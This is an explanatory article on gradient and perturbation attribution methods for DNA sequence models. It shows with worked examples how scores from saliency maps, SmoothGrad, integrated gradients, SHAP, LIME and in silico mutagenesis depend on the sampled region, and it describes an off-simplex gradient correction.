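# Gradient attribution on sequence models: how scores depend on the region sampled, and what local explanations of deep networks can show

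## What are sequence space, attribution and a local explanation?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and returns a score for every part of that input, such as each pixel of an image, each word of a sentence or each letter of a DNA sequence. The full set of scores for one input is an attribution map. A high score should mean that the part had a large effect on the output, though methods differ considerably in how they define "effect". Engineers use these maps to find faults in models, and biologists use them to guess which letters of a genome control the activity of genes.

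Researchers developed several of the standard attribution methods on image classifiers. Text and DNA differ from images in an important way because they are made of discrete symbols. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a DNA molecule has no intermediate steps between the letters A and C.

### Sequences as inputs

A neural network computes with numbers, so a DNA sequence must first be converted into numbers. This is usually done with one-hot encoding, which writes each letter as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A is (1, 0, 0, 0), C is (0, 1, 0, 0), G is (0, 0, 1, 0) and T is (0, 0, 0, 1). A sequence of 200 letters becomes a table with 200 rows and four columns.

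Sequence space is the set of all sequences of a given length over a given alphabet. For example, several of the networks in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) take DNA sequences of 200 letters as input. Each position has three alternative letters, so any one sequence has 600 neighbours that differ from it by a single letter. The whole space contains 4<sup>200</sup> sequences, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup>. Trying every single-letter change to a sequence therefore covers its immediate surroundings but almost none of the rest of the space.

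Most of the direct evidence about attribution on sequences comes from models of regulatory DNA, the DNA that controls when and where genes are active. These models take in DNA letters and predict the results of laboratory measurements, such as whether a certain protein binds there, how accessible the DNA is to the cell's machinery, or how much RNA the cell makes from a gene. The models vary greatly in scale. Some of the networks that Majdandzic and colleagues studied read 200 letters and return only the probability that a particular protein binds. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that reads about a million letters and predicts 5,930 human "tracks". Each track is a series of values along the genome for one kind of measurement in one kind of cell or tissue.

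A motif is a short recurring DNA pattern, often one that a regulatory protein binds. For instance, the human protein AP-1 binds the seven-letter site TGAGTCA, a test case in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024). Biologists hope for an attribution map in which high scores cluster over motifs and the letters in between score close to zero.

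### Why a network has a gradient at all

Researchers train these networks only on sequences, so every training input is a table of zeros and ones. But each network is a chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, which accept any real numbers. If one row of the table is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), a mixture of A and C that no molecule contains, the network still produces an output. It therefore computes a function *F* on all real-valued tables of the right shape, although the training data constrain *F* only at the one-hot points. This causes a separate problem for gradients on DNA.

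The network has a gradient because it is defined on this wider domain. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of the output, one for each number in the input. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. A function defined only on sequences would have no gradient, because its input could not change by a tiny amount.

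### The standard methods

In what follows *F*(*x*) is a single output of the model and *x<sub>i</sub>* is one part of the input *x*.

The oldest gradient method in common use is the saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the weight on each pixel plainly measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular input *x*<sub>0</sub> a linear function approximates it:

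$$F(x) \approx w^{T}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The saliency map is *w*, or its absolute values. One backward pass through the network computes the whole of it.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the corresponding input value, giving *x<sub>i</sub>* · ∂*F*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*. On one-hot DNA, this keeps the derivative for the letter that is present and sets the other three to zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The method therefore implicitly compares the input with one of all zeros, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. For DNA, an all-zero input is a sequence with no letter at any position.

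SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over *n* copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Averaging is used because derivatives can change sharply over very short distances. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the derivatives at one pixel between two images that a person could not tell apart, and found that they changed significantly. When Majdandzic and colleagues applied the method to DNA, they used 25 noisy copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

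Integrated gradients needs a baseline *x*′, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the explanation is about. The method adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that these scores sum to exactly *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. They motivate the method with a function of one variable that rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map gives the variable a score of 0 even though it alone produced the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it a score of 1, because the path from 0 to 2 includes the section where the function rises. The flat section is an example of saturation,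 where the output has reached its limit and further change to the input in the same direction barely affects it.

In silico mutagenesis (ISM) does not use gradients. It replaces one letter at a time and records the change in output, *F*(*x* with letter *a* at position *i*) − *F*(*x*). For 200 letters of DNA, this means running the network on the original and its 600 neighbours, all of which are real sequences. ISM can still miss inputs that contribute to the output. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network in which either of two inputs is enough to bring the output to its limit. When both are present, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero.

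SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine revealing the *M* parts of an input one by one, and noting how much the model's expected output changes when part *i* appears. The SHAP value of *i* is the average of that change over all possible orders. Writing *v*(*S*) for the expected output when only the parts in the set *S* are known, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define it as

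$$\phi_i=\sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The number of sets doubles with each additional part, so people use approximations for all but short inputs. DeepSHAP is an approximation designed for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues that runs the network on the input and on a reference input, then passes the differences between the two runs back through the layers and divides them among the inputs.

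LIME, finally, fits a surrogate model: a simple model *g* that imitates the network's outputs over a set of sampled inputs. To explain a classifier's verdict on a document, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete words at random many times over, run the classifier on each mutilated copy *z*, and choose the *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(F(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

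Here *z*′ records which words remain in *z*, π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(*g*) penalises complicated surrogates. When *g* is linear, its coefficients are the attribution scores.

These definitions give different scores even for a function as simple as min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>). Sundararajan and colleagues take the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to *x*<sub>1</sub>, because *x*<sub>1</sub> is the smaller variable along the whole line from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation assigns half to each variable, because the output rises only when the second variable is changed, and each variable comes second in one of the two orders. Resetting either variable alone to 0, as in ISM, lowers the output by the full 1. All three calculations are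 correct, but they measure different things about the function, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between the first two is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Each method requires choosing what to compare the input with, or which other inputs to try, and that choice determines the region of input space that the scores describe.

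### True of the model, true of the world

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Human approval is therefore not a test of faithfulness. The same applies to DNA, where a map that highlights a textbook motif is plausible but may not be faithful.

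An explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong about the world. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to the message headers and have no bearing on religion. If that explanation is faithful, it shows that the model has learned something false, or at least useless outside this collection of messages.

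In practice, errors of the attribution method are hard to separate from errors of the model. An attribution map of a regulatory sequence might give a high score to a letter outside any known motif. The method may have produced noise. Or the score may be faithful and the model mistaken, a possibility that Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) stress in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, because experiments have measured only a tiny fraction of possible sequences and a model may predict badly away from them. Or the letter may matter in the cell, which would be a new finding. The map looks the same in all three cases. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experimental test that separated the faults of the method from those of the model, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead. Sarpong and Commey warn that an attribution score describes the model's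 output relative to some reference, and that it shows what an intervention would do in the world only under further assumptions, which researchers rarely state.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation is a simple account of a model's behaviour that is meant to hold near one input, while a global explanation is meant to hold over the whole distribution of inputs or a large, specified part of it. All the methods above are local in that they explain one prediction at a time, but the region of input space used to compute the scores can range from a single point to the whole line between the input and a distant baseline.

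Ribeiro and colleagues write that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity". For example, suppose that a network predicts high activity whenever a DNA sequence contains a certain motif, and that a second copy adds nothing. In a sequence with two copies, ISM gives the letters of both copies scores near zero, because mutating one copy leaves the other intact. In a sequence with one copy, the motif's seven or eight letters determine the output. Both maps are locally faithful, but someone who had only the first would conclude that the network ignores the motif.

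The central problem with attribution maps is that a map describes one input, but readers often take it as a rule about the model. They go from "these letters score highly in this sequence" to "the model uses this motif", or from a low score to "the model does not depend on this position". These conclusions may be right, but a single map is not enough evidence for them. In the newsgroup case, Ribeiro and colleagues also counted the word "Posting" in the training data. It appeared in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those messages belonged to the atheism class. These counts, rather than the explanation of one message, make it likely that the classifier relies on the word in general. A single map of a 200-letter DNA sequence comes with no such evidence. If it was made with ISM, it is based on 601 sequences, which are the original and the 600 that differ from it by one letter.

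## How does the sampled region change the attribution score?

An attribution score summarises a model's behaviour over a set of inputs, so two methods that use different sets can give the same letter very different scores without either being wrong.

### Attribution as function fitting

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight attribution methods are versions of one procedure, which they call local function approximation. The procedure fits a simple function to the model over a chosen set of inputs. It has four ingredients:

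- the model *F*;
- a class 𝒢 of simple functions, such as all linear functions;
- a neighbourhood distribution 𝒵, which generates random changes ξ to the input *x*<sub>0</sub>, and so determines which altered inputs *x*<sub>ξ</sub> occur and how often;
- a loss ℓ, which measures how badly a simple function *g* matches *F* at an altered input.

The explanation is the simple function with the lowest average loss over the neighbourhood:

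$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\;\ell(F,g,x_0,\xi)$$

All eight methods use a linear function *g*, whose coefficients *w* are the attribution scores, so they differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. For the loss, some use the squared difference between the outputs of *F* and *g*. Others use the squared difference between their gradients, which Han and colleagues call gradient matching.

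Gradient matching can be used to fit a linear function, whose gradient *w* is the same everywhere. Minimising the average of ‖∇*F*(*x*<sub>ξ</sub>) − *w*‖² then makes *w* the mean of the sampled gradients. If the samples are drawn by adding Gaussian noise to *x*<sub>0</sub>, this mean is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to zero, it approaches the ordinary saliency map.

The table below gives all eight. Occlusion sets one part of the input to zero and records how far the output falls. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, estimates SHAP values by regression. C-LIME is a variant of LIME for continuous inputs.

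| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood of *x*<sub>0</sub> | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | *x*<sub>0</sub> plus Gaussian noise, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | *x*<sub>0</sub> plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME | *x*<sub>0</sub> plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | *x*<sub>0</sub> times a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
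| Gradient times input | *x*<sub>0</sub> times a random number between *a* and 1, as *a* approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | *x*<sub>0</sub> with random parts set to zero, weighted towards copies close to *x*<sub>0</sub> | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | *x*<sub>0</sub> with random parts set to zero, weighted by a formula from game theory | Squared error |
| Occlusion | *x*<sub>0</sub> with one part at a time set to zero | Squared error on the fall in output |

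A neighbourhood in this sense need not consist of inputs that resemble *x*<sub>0</sub>. KernelSHAP gives a copy that keeps *k* of *M* parts a weight proportional to

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

which has the same value for *k* and for *M* − *k*. With ten parts, a copy that has lost nine of them counts as much as a copy that has lost only one. Both count 70 times as much as any copy that keeps five.

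DeepLIFT does not fit the framework, because two networks that compute the same function can receive different DeepLIFT scores. The methods in the table are also difficult to apply to DNA sequences. Several switch off parts of the input, but DNA has no blank letter. The others change the input continuously, but DNA letters are discrete. Han and colleagues conclude that none of the eight methods suits inputs with several discrete values, and they advise users to design their own neighbourhood of discrete changes. A library of mutated sequences is such a neighbourhood, and SQUID, the surrogate method of Seitz and colleagues, fits its simple models to one.

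### Why SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree

SmoothGrad and C-LIME look like different kinds of method. SmoothGrad needs access to the network's gradients, while C-LIME needs only its outputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that the two converge to the same scores as the number of samples grows, provided both use the same Gaussian noise. C-LIME gets there by simplifying LIME. It adds noise to the input instead of deleting parts, gives every sample equal weight, and drops the penalty on complicated surrogates. For noise with covariance matrix Σ, both methods converge to

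$$\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{cov}\big(a,F(a)\big),\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(x,\Sigma)$$

When the noise is uncorrelated across features and has the same variance σ² in each, the score of feature *i* is cov(*F*(*a*), *a<sub>i</sub>*)/σ², which is the slope from regressing the output on that feature. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which states that for Gaussian *a* with covariance Σ, cov(*a*, *F*(*a*)) equals Σ times the average gradient of *F*. The model's average gradient over the sampled region therefore equals the slope of the best linear fit to the model there.

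So the choice of region matters more here than the choice between gradients and perturbations. Both methods give the same score when the noise is the same, and changing the amount of noise can change the score for both.

Agarwal and colleagues also show that if the gradient of *F* never exceeds *B* in size, the expected scores of two inputs at distance *D* differ by at most *DB*/(2σ). A wider cloud tightens this bound because nearby inputs then share most of their samples, but its scores describe a larger area and may miss what happens close to *x*. In their experiments, however, both methods needed fewer samples to reach stable scores when the variance was smaller.

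The theorem holds for Gaussian noise on continuous features. It does not apply to ordinary LIME on text, which deletes whole words.

### No explanation fits every region

The framework also accounts for the disagreements between attribution methods that practitioners run into, an explanation that Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeat. Methods disagree because they fit the model over different neighbourhoods with different losses. Han and colleagues add a theorem, which they call "no free lunch" after similar results in learning theory. It uses the distance between the model and the class of simple functions:

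$$d(F,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\,\max_{x}\,\ell(F,g,x)$$

The quantity *d*(*F*, 𝒢) is the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any simple function in 𝒢 can achieve when approximating *F*. The theorem states that if an explanation *g*\* has a loss of at most ε everywhere in one neighbourhood of *x*<sub>0</sub>, then *x*<sub>0</sub> has another neighbourhood in which the loss of *g*\* reaches *d*(*F*, 𝒢) or more.

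The proof uses the input where *g*\* has its largest loss. That loss is at least *d*(*F*, 𝒢), because no function in the class has a worst-case loss below *d*(*F*, 𝒢). The second neighbourhood is the line segment from *x*<sub>0</sub> to that input. For sequences, most points on the segment are tables that encode no sequence, but a neighbourhood made of just the two endpoints works equally well.

The theorem is weaker than its name might suggest. The second neighbourhood can contain inputs that nobody cares about, and the theorem doesn't specify how far from *x*<sub>0</sub> one must go before the explanation fails. If *F* is linear, then *d*(*F*, 𝒢) is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. But the theorem does imply that, for a complicated model, we can't say in general which explanation is best until someone specifies the region.

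Tests of explanations also depend on the region sampled. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country's population, economy and health. For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how far the prediction moved. If the ranking is right, it should move little. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and saliency maps did best when Gaussian noise was added. A benchmark that sets features to zero therefore favours methods that delete features or compare the input with zero.

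### A worked example: two redundant sites

Suppose that a regulatory sequence contains two different sites, A and B, of seven letters each, and that either one is enough for full activity. Let *a* be 1 when site A is intact and 0 when any of its letters has changed, and define *b* in the same way for B. The model's output is

$$F=a+b-ab$$

This equals 1 when at least one site is intact and 0 when both are broken. Both sites are intact in the original (wild-type) sequence.

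Removing A or B alone from the wild type leaves the output at 1, so each scores 0, as with the two copies of a motif in the earlier ISM example.

Now mutate every letter independently with probability *r*, collect many such sequences, and fit an additive function *c* + *w*<sub>A</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>B</sub>*b* to the outputs by least squares. Each site stays intact with probability *q* = (1 − *r*)<sup>7</sup>. Because the two sites mutate independently, the best weight for A is the average output when A is intact minus the average output when it is broken. With A intact, the output is always 1. With A broken, the output equals *b*, which averages *q*. Hence

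$$w_A=1-q=1-(1-r)^7$$

Site A matters only in sequences where B is broken, and *w*<sub>A</sub> is the share of such sequences in the library. This weight is 0.07 at a mutation rate of 1% and 0.52 at 10%. In uniformly random DNA, each letter has a 75% chance of differing from the wild type, so B is almost always broken and the weight is almost 1.

All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. The score of 0 is the effect of removing A from this sequence, while the score near 1 is the effect of adding A to a random piece of DNA. The 0.52 is an average over a population in which A has no effect in 48% of the sequences and determines the output in the other 52%, so it does not describe the effect of A in any individual sequence.

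The best additive fit can also be poor. It explains 13% of the variance in the output at a 1% mutation rate, 69% at 10%, and nearly all of it in random DNA. This example also illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem. The constant function *g* = 1 matches the true output for the wild type and for the two sequences missing one site, but when both sites are missing it still predicts 1 and the true output is 0.

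Most attribution maps score letters rather than whole sites, and the sampled region affects letter scores and site scores differently. A letter in site A matters only if the other six letters of A are intact and site B is broken. Its weight in an additive fit is therefore (1 − *r*)<sup>6</sup> × [1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>7</sup>].

| Sequences sampled | Share with B intact | Weight of site A | Weight of one letter in A |
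|---|---|---|---|
| Wild type, with only A altered | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% mutation | 93% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 10% mutation | 48% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Uniformly random DNA | 0.006% | 0.9999 | 0.0002 |

The weight of the site rises steadily with the mutation rate. The weight of a letter rises, peaks at a mutation rate of about 10.5%, and then falls almost to zero, because a single correct letter is useless when the rest of the site is gone. Letter scores are therefore close to zero both in the wild type, where the site is intact, and in random DNA, where it is missing.

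These numbers depend on the assumption that any change breaks a site. In real models, one change can weaken a site much less than two. When Seitz and colleagues mutated a seven-letter AP-1 site, almost all combinations of two or more changes brought the network's prediction close to its background level. If sites A and B each still worked after any one change, the weight of A at a 10% mutation rate would be 0.15 instead of 0.52. The weight would still rise from 0 to almost 1 as the sampled sequences became less similar to the wild type.

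Integrated gradients gives yet another value, 0.5 for each site. Along the straight line from no sites to both sites, *a* and *b* increase together from 0 to 1. The derivative of *F* with respect to *a* is 1 − *b*, which averages 0.5 over the line.

### How far the samples lie from the original

Two methods that both count as local may sample almost none of the same sequences. DeepSTARR, a network that predicts how strongly a stretch of fruit-fly DNA activates genes, takes an input of 249 letters. ISM uses sequences exactly one change away from the original, whereas sequences in a library with a 10% mutation rate have a mean of 249 × 0.1 = 24.9 changes, with a standard deviation of √(249 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.7.

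| Sequences sampled | Letters changed, out of 249 (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| ISM | 1 |
| 1% mutation | 2.5 ± 1.6 |
| 10% mutation | 24.9 ± 4.7 |
| Uniformly random DNA | 186.8 ± 6.8 |

ISM and the 10% library have almost no overlap. A 10% library of 100,000 variants has roughly a one in 90,000 chance of containing a sequence within one change of the original. A 1% library is much closer to ISM, because about 29% of its members are either the original or differ from it by one letter. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, use both rates for different analyses and write that no single library design can capture everything in sequence space.

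SmoothGrad is harder to place on this scale because its noise moves the input a long way without moving it towards any other sequence. Seitz and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every number in the one-hot table. For 249 letters the table has 996 numbers, so a noisy copy typically lies 0.25 × √996 ≈ 7.9 from the original in straight-line distance. Replacing one letter moves the table by √2, because one entry falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, so replacing 31 letters moves it by √62 ≈ 7.9. But the noisy copy does not resemble a sequence with 31 replacements. Picking the letter with the largest number in each row would recover all but one or two of the original letters.

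### Local methods that depend on distant inputs

Some methods explain a single prediction but rely on inputs from the whole population. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a function of two variables that equals 2*x*<sub>2</sub>² when *x*<sub>1</sub> is positive and −*x*<sub>2</sub>² otherwise. With *x*<sub>2</sub> fixed at 2, the output is 8 when *x*<sub>1</sub> is positive and −4 otherwise. If attribution described local behaviour, *x*<sub>1</sub> would score highly near zero, where a tiny change can switch the output from one value to the other, and much lower at *x*<sub>1</sub> = 3.

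By contrast, if both variables follow independent standard normal distributions, the SHAP value of *x*<sub>1</sub> is 3.75 for every positive *x*<sub>1</sub> and −3.75 for every negative one, whatever its distance from zero. This is because SHAP fills in a missing feature with values from the whole population, and half of those values lie on the other side of the boundary wherever *x*<sub>1</sub> started. LIME for tabular data showed the same flat pattern in the experiment. It weights each copy by how many features the copy retains, so a copy with one feature replaced counts as close to the original even if the new value is extreme.

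Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to replacement values close to the original ones, so the score of *x*<sub>1</sub> shrinks as *x*<sub>1</sub> moves away from the boundary. They also found that fitting a straight line close to the input can give misleading scores. When *x*<sub>1</sub> was between −0.4 and 0, the fit extended across the boundary and gave *x*<sub>2</sub> a positive score, although increasing *x*<sub>2</sub> from 2 lowers the output everywhere on the input's side.

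*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) makes the stronger criticism that SHAP can give nonzero values to features the model does not use for the input being explained. Consider a model that uses only features 1 and 2 when a sixth feature is negative, and only features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input where the sixth feature is negative, the SHAP values of features 3 and 4 are generally not zero, and they grow with the probability that the sixth feature is positive in the population. This happens even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for models that are linear inside box-shaped regions, and show that LIME also has trouble with such models.

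*VARSHAP* (2025) argues that SHAP and integrated gradients can give arbitrarily different scores at an input for two piecewise linear models that behave identically near it, because the models differ elsewhere.

Amoukou and Brunel regard a non-zero score for an unused feature as a failure of the method. That is fair if the reader wants to know which formula produced this prediction. But SHAP compares the input with the population, and features 3 and 4 do matter in that comparison, just as site A matters in random DNA. It is a mistake to read a SHAP score as showing which features the formula behind this prediction used.

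### Choosing the region

In LIME, the kernel width controls how quickly a sample loses weight as it gets further from the input. The default is ¾√*n* for *n* features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that this default "cannot be regarded as truly local". For example, with 100 features scaled to unit variance, the default width is 7.5, while a typical sample lies about 10 from the centre of the data. Much of the population therefore keeps substantial weight.

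There is no agreed way to choose the width. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width where the model is highly nonlinear, but notes that users often do not know the model's shape in advance and that repeated runs can give conflicting results. Some variants choose the width automatically. One of them, OptiLIME, described in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), looks for a balance between a close fit to the model and scores that stay the same from run to run. These criteria help find a width that gives reliable scores, but the user still has to decide whether the question is about one mutation or about random DNA.

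The sampling region is harder to choose for long inputs, because the number of possible altered copies grows with each added word. According to *Focus-LIME* (2026), sampling from a very large neighbourhood can produce unfaithful explanations of language models, so the method first uses a proxy to narrow the neighbourhood.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) lets the user decide how local an explanation should be. For inputs made of yes-or-no features, it gives each altered input *z* a probability proportional to exp(−σ*h*), where *h* is the number of features that differ from the original. The user sets σ, and σ = 0 makes all inputs equally likely. A DNA mutation library follows the same formula with σ = ln[3(1 − *r*)/*r*], where *r* is the mutation rate, so choosing a mutation rate also sets the kernel width. This gives σ = 5.7 for a 1% mutation rate, 3.3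 for 10% and 0 for uniformly random DNA.

Their main theorem relates an explanation's fidelity error to its relevance error. The fidelity error is the average squared gap between the linear explanation and the model, divided by four. The relevance error measures how much the model's output varies among inputs that the explanation cannot distinguish from the original. If the explanation uses at most *k* features, the relevance error is at most (1 + *e*<sup>−σ</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup> times the fidelity error. With five features, this factor is 32 when σ = 0 but only about 1.7 when σ = 2.2, which means each yes-or-no feature is changed with 10% probability. The guarantee is much stronger for narrow regions, but it covers only the region the user chose.

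Amoukou and Brunel instead derive regions from the data. For each example, they measure how much worse the prediction becomes when they refit the predictor without a given feature. They then group examples with similar results and assign each group its average importance. This avoids choosing a kernel width, but the scores no longer show how the original network uses a feature. A predictor trained without the feature can use others in its place, so the scores show how useful the feature is for predicting the outcome.

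Another option is to report scores for several regions. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting them over a range of widths, which needs no extra model runs in their method because it only reweights the existing samples. Reweighting is harder to apply to mutation libraries. A 10% library of 100,000 variants of a 249-letter sequence will probably contain no sequence with fewer than six changes, so it can't be reweighted into a 1% library, and each mutation rate needs its own sample. For the redundant sites, the plot would show the weight of A rising from 0 towards 1 as the mutation rate increased. A biologist could infer from this that something else in the sequence was doing the same job as A, which the score of 0 at the wild type would not reveal.

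## Does a gradient predict what happens when a letter is replaced?

A saliency map has the smallest sampled region of any method, since a gradient describes the model only at the input and an infinitesimal distance around it. A biologist reading the map usually has a larger change in mind, such as replacing an A with a C, which moves the input to another one-hot table.

The gradient does give an estimate for such a replacement. Write *G<sub>a</sub>* for the derivative of the output with respect to the entry for letter *a* at some position. Swapping *a* for *b* lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. A first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the model as linear around the input, therefore predicts a change of

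$$F(x_{a\to b})-F(x)\approx G_b-G_a$$

Using gradients to predict the effect of replacing a letter can go wrong in three ways. First, most maps display single entries of *G* rather than differences between entries, and a single entry can be large for reasons unrelated to sequences. Second, the output may change nonlinearly between the original letter and its replacement. Third, methods that account for this nonlinearity, such as integrated gradients, evaluate the network at inputs that encode no sequence.

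### Gradients that point away from every sequence

The four numbers that encode a DNA letter sum to 1. All vectors of four non-negative numbers with that sum form a simplex, here a tetrahedron with A, C, G and T at its corners. Training and test data lie only at the corners. The network's output can therefore take any value off the simplex, where the numbers sum to something else, without causing a wrong prediction.

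We can add the term *c*(*x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>C</sub> + *x*<sub>G</sub> + *x*<sub>T</sub> − 1) for one position to a trained network *F* without changing its predictions, because the term is zero for every sequence. But all four derivatives at that position increase by *c*. If *c* is large enough, a position with no effect on the output becomes the tallest in the saliency map.

Majdandzic and colleagues proposed removing the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to the simplex. The vector *n* = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) has length 1 and points in the perpendicular direction, so the unwanted part is (*G* · *n*)*n*. Since *G* · *n* is half the sum of the four derivatives, every entry of (*G* · *n*)*n* is a quarter of the sum, which is their mean μ:

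$$G^{\text{corrected}}=G-(G\cdot n)\,n=G-\mu\,(1,1,1,1)$$

The correction takes one line of code and cancels the constant *c* exactly, but the data still don't fully determine the gradient, because there are no data points inside the simplex either.

Suppose a sequence has an A at some position, and the derivatives there for A, C, G and T are (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6). Subtracting their mean, 0.75, gives the corrected gradient (0.15, −0.05, 0.05, −0.15). The correction lowers the A's gradient-times-input score from 0.9 to 0.15. The predicted effect of replacing A with C is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 before the correction and −0.05 − 0.15 = −0.2 after it, because the mean cancels. The correction changes the attribution map but not the predicted effect of any replacement, so anyone who already works with differences doesn't need it.

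Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024) showed in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* that the corrected score can also be derived from ISM. Practitioners usually turn ISM results into a map by subtracting the mean effect at each position. In the example, the predicted effects of having A, C, G or T are 0, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, with a mean of −0.15. Subtracting that mean gives the A a score of 0.15, the same as the geometric correction. The score is three quarters of the average loss from replacing the letter.

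### How often gradients leave the simplex

The angle α between a gradient and the simplex satisfies sin α = (*G* · *n*)/‖*G*‖. In the example above, α is 81.5°, so the gradient is almost perpendicular to the simplex.

Majdandzic and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters to find out how common this is. Each positive sequence contained three to five motifs from a pool of ten, which represented the binding sites of five proteins. The negative sequences contained motifs from a much larger pool. They trained four convolutional networks to tell the two apart, 50 times each from different random starting weights. The table compares the angles they found with those of a vector pointing in a random direction in four dimensions.

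| Angle to the simplex | Share of positions in each map | Share for a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Above 30° | about 20–40% | 39% |
| Above 45° | about 10–20% | 18% |
| Above 60° | about 5–15% | 6% |

Majdandzic and colleagues conclude that the learned function largely aligns with the simplex even though nothing forces it to. That seems generous given the last column, where, at the upper end of each range, large angles are at least as common as they would be if the gradient had no relation to the simplex. However, many of the large angles occur at positions with low scores, where they do little harm.

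Larger random starting weights produced more off-simplex gradient, which fits the idea that training leaves much of this component as it found it.

The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the planted motifs on three measures of similarity. This held for saliency maps, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines. Agreement with planted motifs shows that a map matches how the sequences were made, which may differ from what the network computes. The geometric argument for faithfulness is stronger, because the correction removes only a component that cannot affect the estimate for any replacement.

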